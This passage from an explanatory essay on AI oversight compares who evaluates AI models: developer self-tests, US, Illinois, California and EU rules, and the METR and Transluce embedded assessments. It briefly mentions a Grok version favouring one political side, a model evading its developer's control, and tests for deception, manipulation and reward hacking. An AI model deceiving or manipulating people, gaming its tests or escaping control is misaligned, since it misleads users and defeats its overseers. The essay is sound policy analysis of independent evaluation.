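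A judge's evaluation remains in use for years, until the next one, but a model's can become outdated with the next release. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version had stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservative ones. An evaluator who relied on the Grok 3 results would have missed the change.

### 9. Decide who evaluates

Most judges do not choose the people who evaluate them. AI companies have much more control over who evaluates their models.

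A developer is well placed to evaluate its own model because it can test every version during training, see the model's full reasoning and search records of ordinary use. But it also benefits from a good score. Its staff choose the requests, the graders and the minimum scores, and small favorable choices at each stage can add up to an inflated result without anyone cheating.

The US government allows federal buyers to rely on developers' own tests. In the memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Russell Vought (2025) tells agencies to buy only language models that comply with principles of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". An agency that wants more than the basic documents may ask for the vendor's own bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics, but the memorandum does not require an outside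 evaluator to run or check those tests.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must explain each departure from the law, and the developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

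The Illinois audits cover catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The law could cover a model that evades its developer's control, but it would not cover one that gives worse help to supporters of side A.

California's SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, creates a list of approved auditors but doesn't require developers to use one. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), auditors can take market-rate fees from the company they assess, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to give a favorable result, but an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) covers the risks of such "auditee pays" arrangements, and the alternatives to them, in an appendix.

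According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, the European Union's voluntary code calls for independent external evaluations but exempts models "similarly safe" to one that has already complied and developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

Companies have also committed to more than these laws require. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was starting to get employee-like access and would publish its results. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. Of the four, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the task closest to evaluating character. It will review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

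The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show how much control a company can keep over an assessment. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. But Transluce takes no payment, keeps editorial control, will report which requests OpenAI declined and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

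| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | What it covers | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal purchasing | The vendor can test its own model | Truthfulness and political neutrality | Agencies may ask for the results |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer hires an independent auditor | Compliance with a law on catastrophic risk | A redacted report |
| California | The developer, if it wants an audit | Risks from AI systems | Auditors' methods, in yearly reports to the legislature |
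| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Risk assessments | METR's published results |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of its models' behavior | Transluce's report, after any redactions |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI has fallen short of Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic on employee-level access. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

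The harder dispute has been over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites unnamed sources who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over outside evaluators in early October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information. Companies have trade secrets to protect, but an evaluator whose report needs the company's approval is in a weaker position than a Utah commissioner, who can publish a negative finding over a judge's objection.

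Developers and outsiders should probably divide the work. Developers should keep running frequent tests, because nobody else can test every version in time. Outsiders should control the floors, the unpublished test requests, the checks on graders and the final report, because a developer's self-interest does the most damage there. A public body or a pooled industry fund could pay the outsiders, so that no developer could punish a bad report by ending the contract.

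Outsiders can do some of this work without the companies' permission. Timoneda, a political scientist at Purdue University, tested the six systems without the kind of access that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating with their evaluators. A university, newspaper or bar association could run the paired test of impartiality on any released model, but would still need a developer's cooperation to study unreleased models, activity logs and ordinary conversations.
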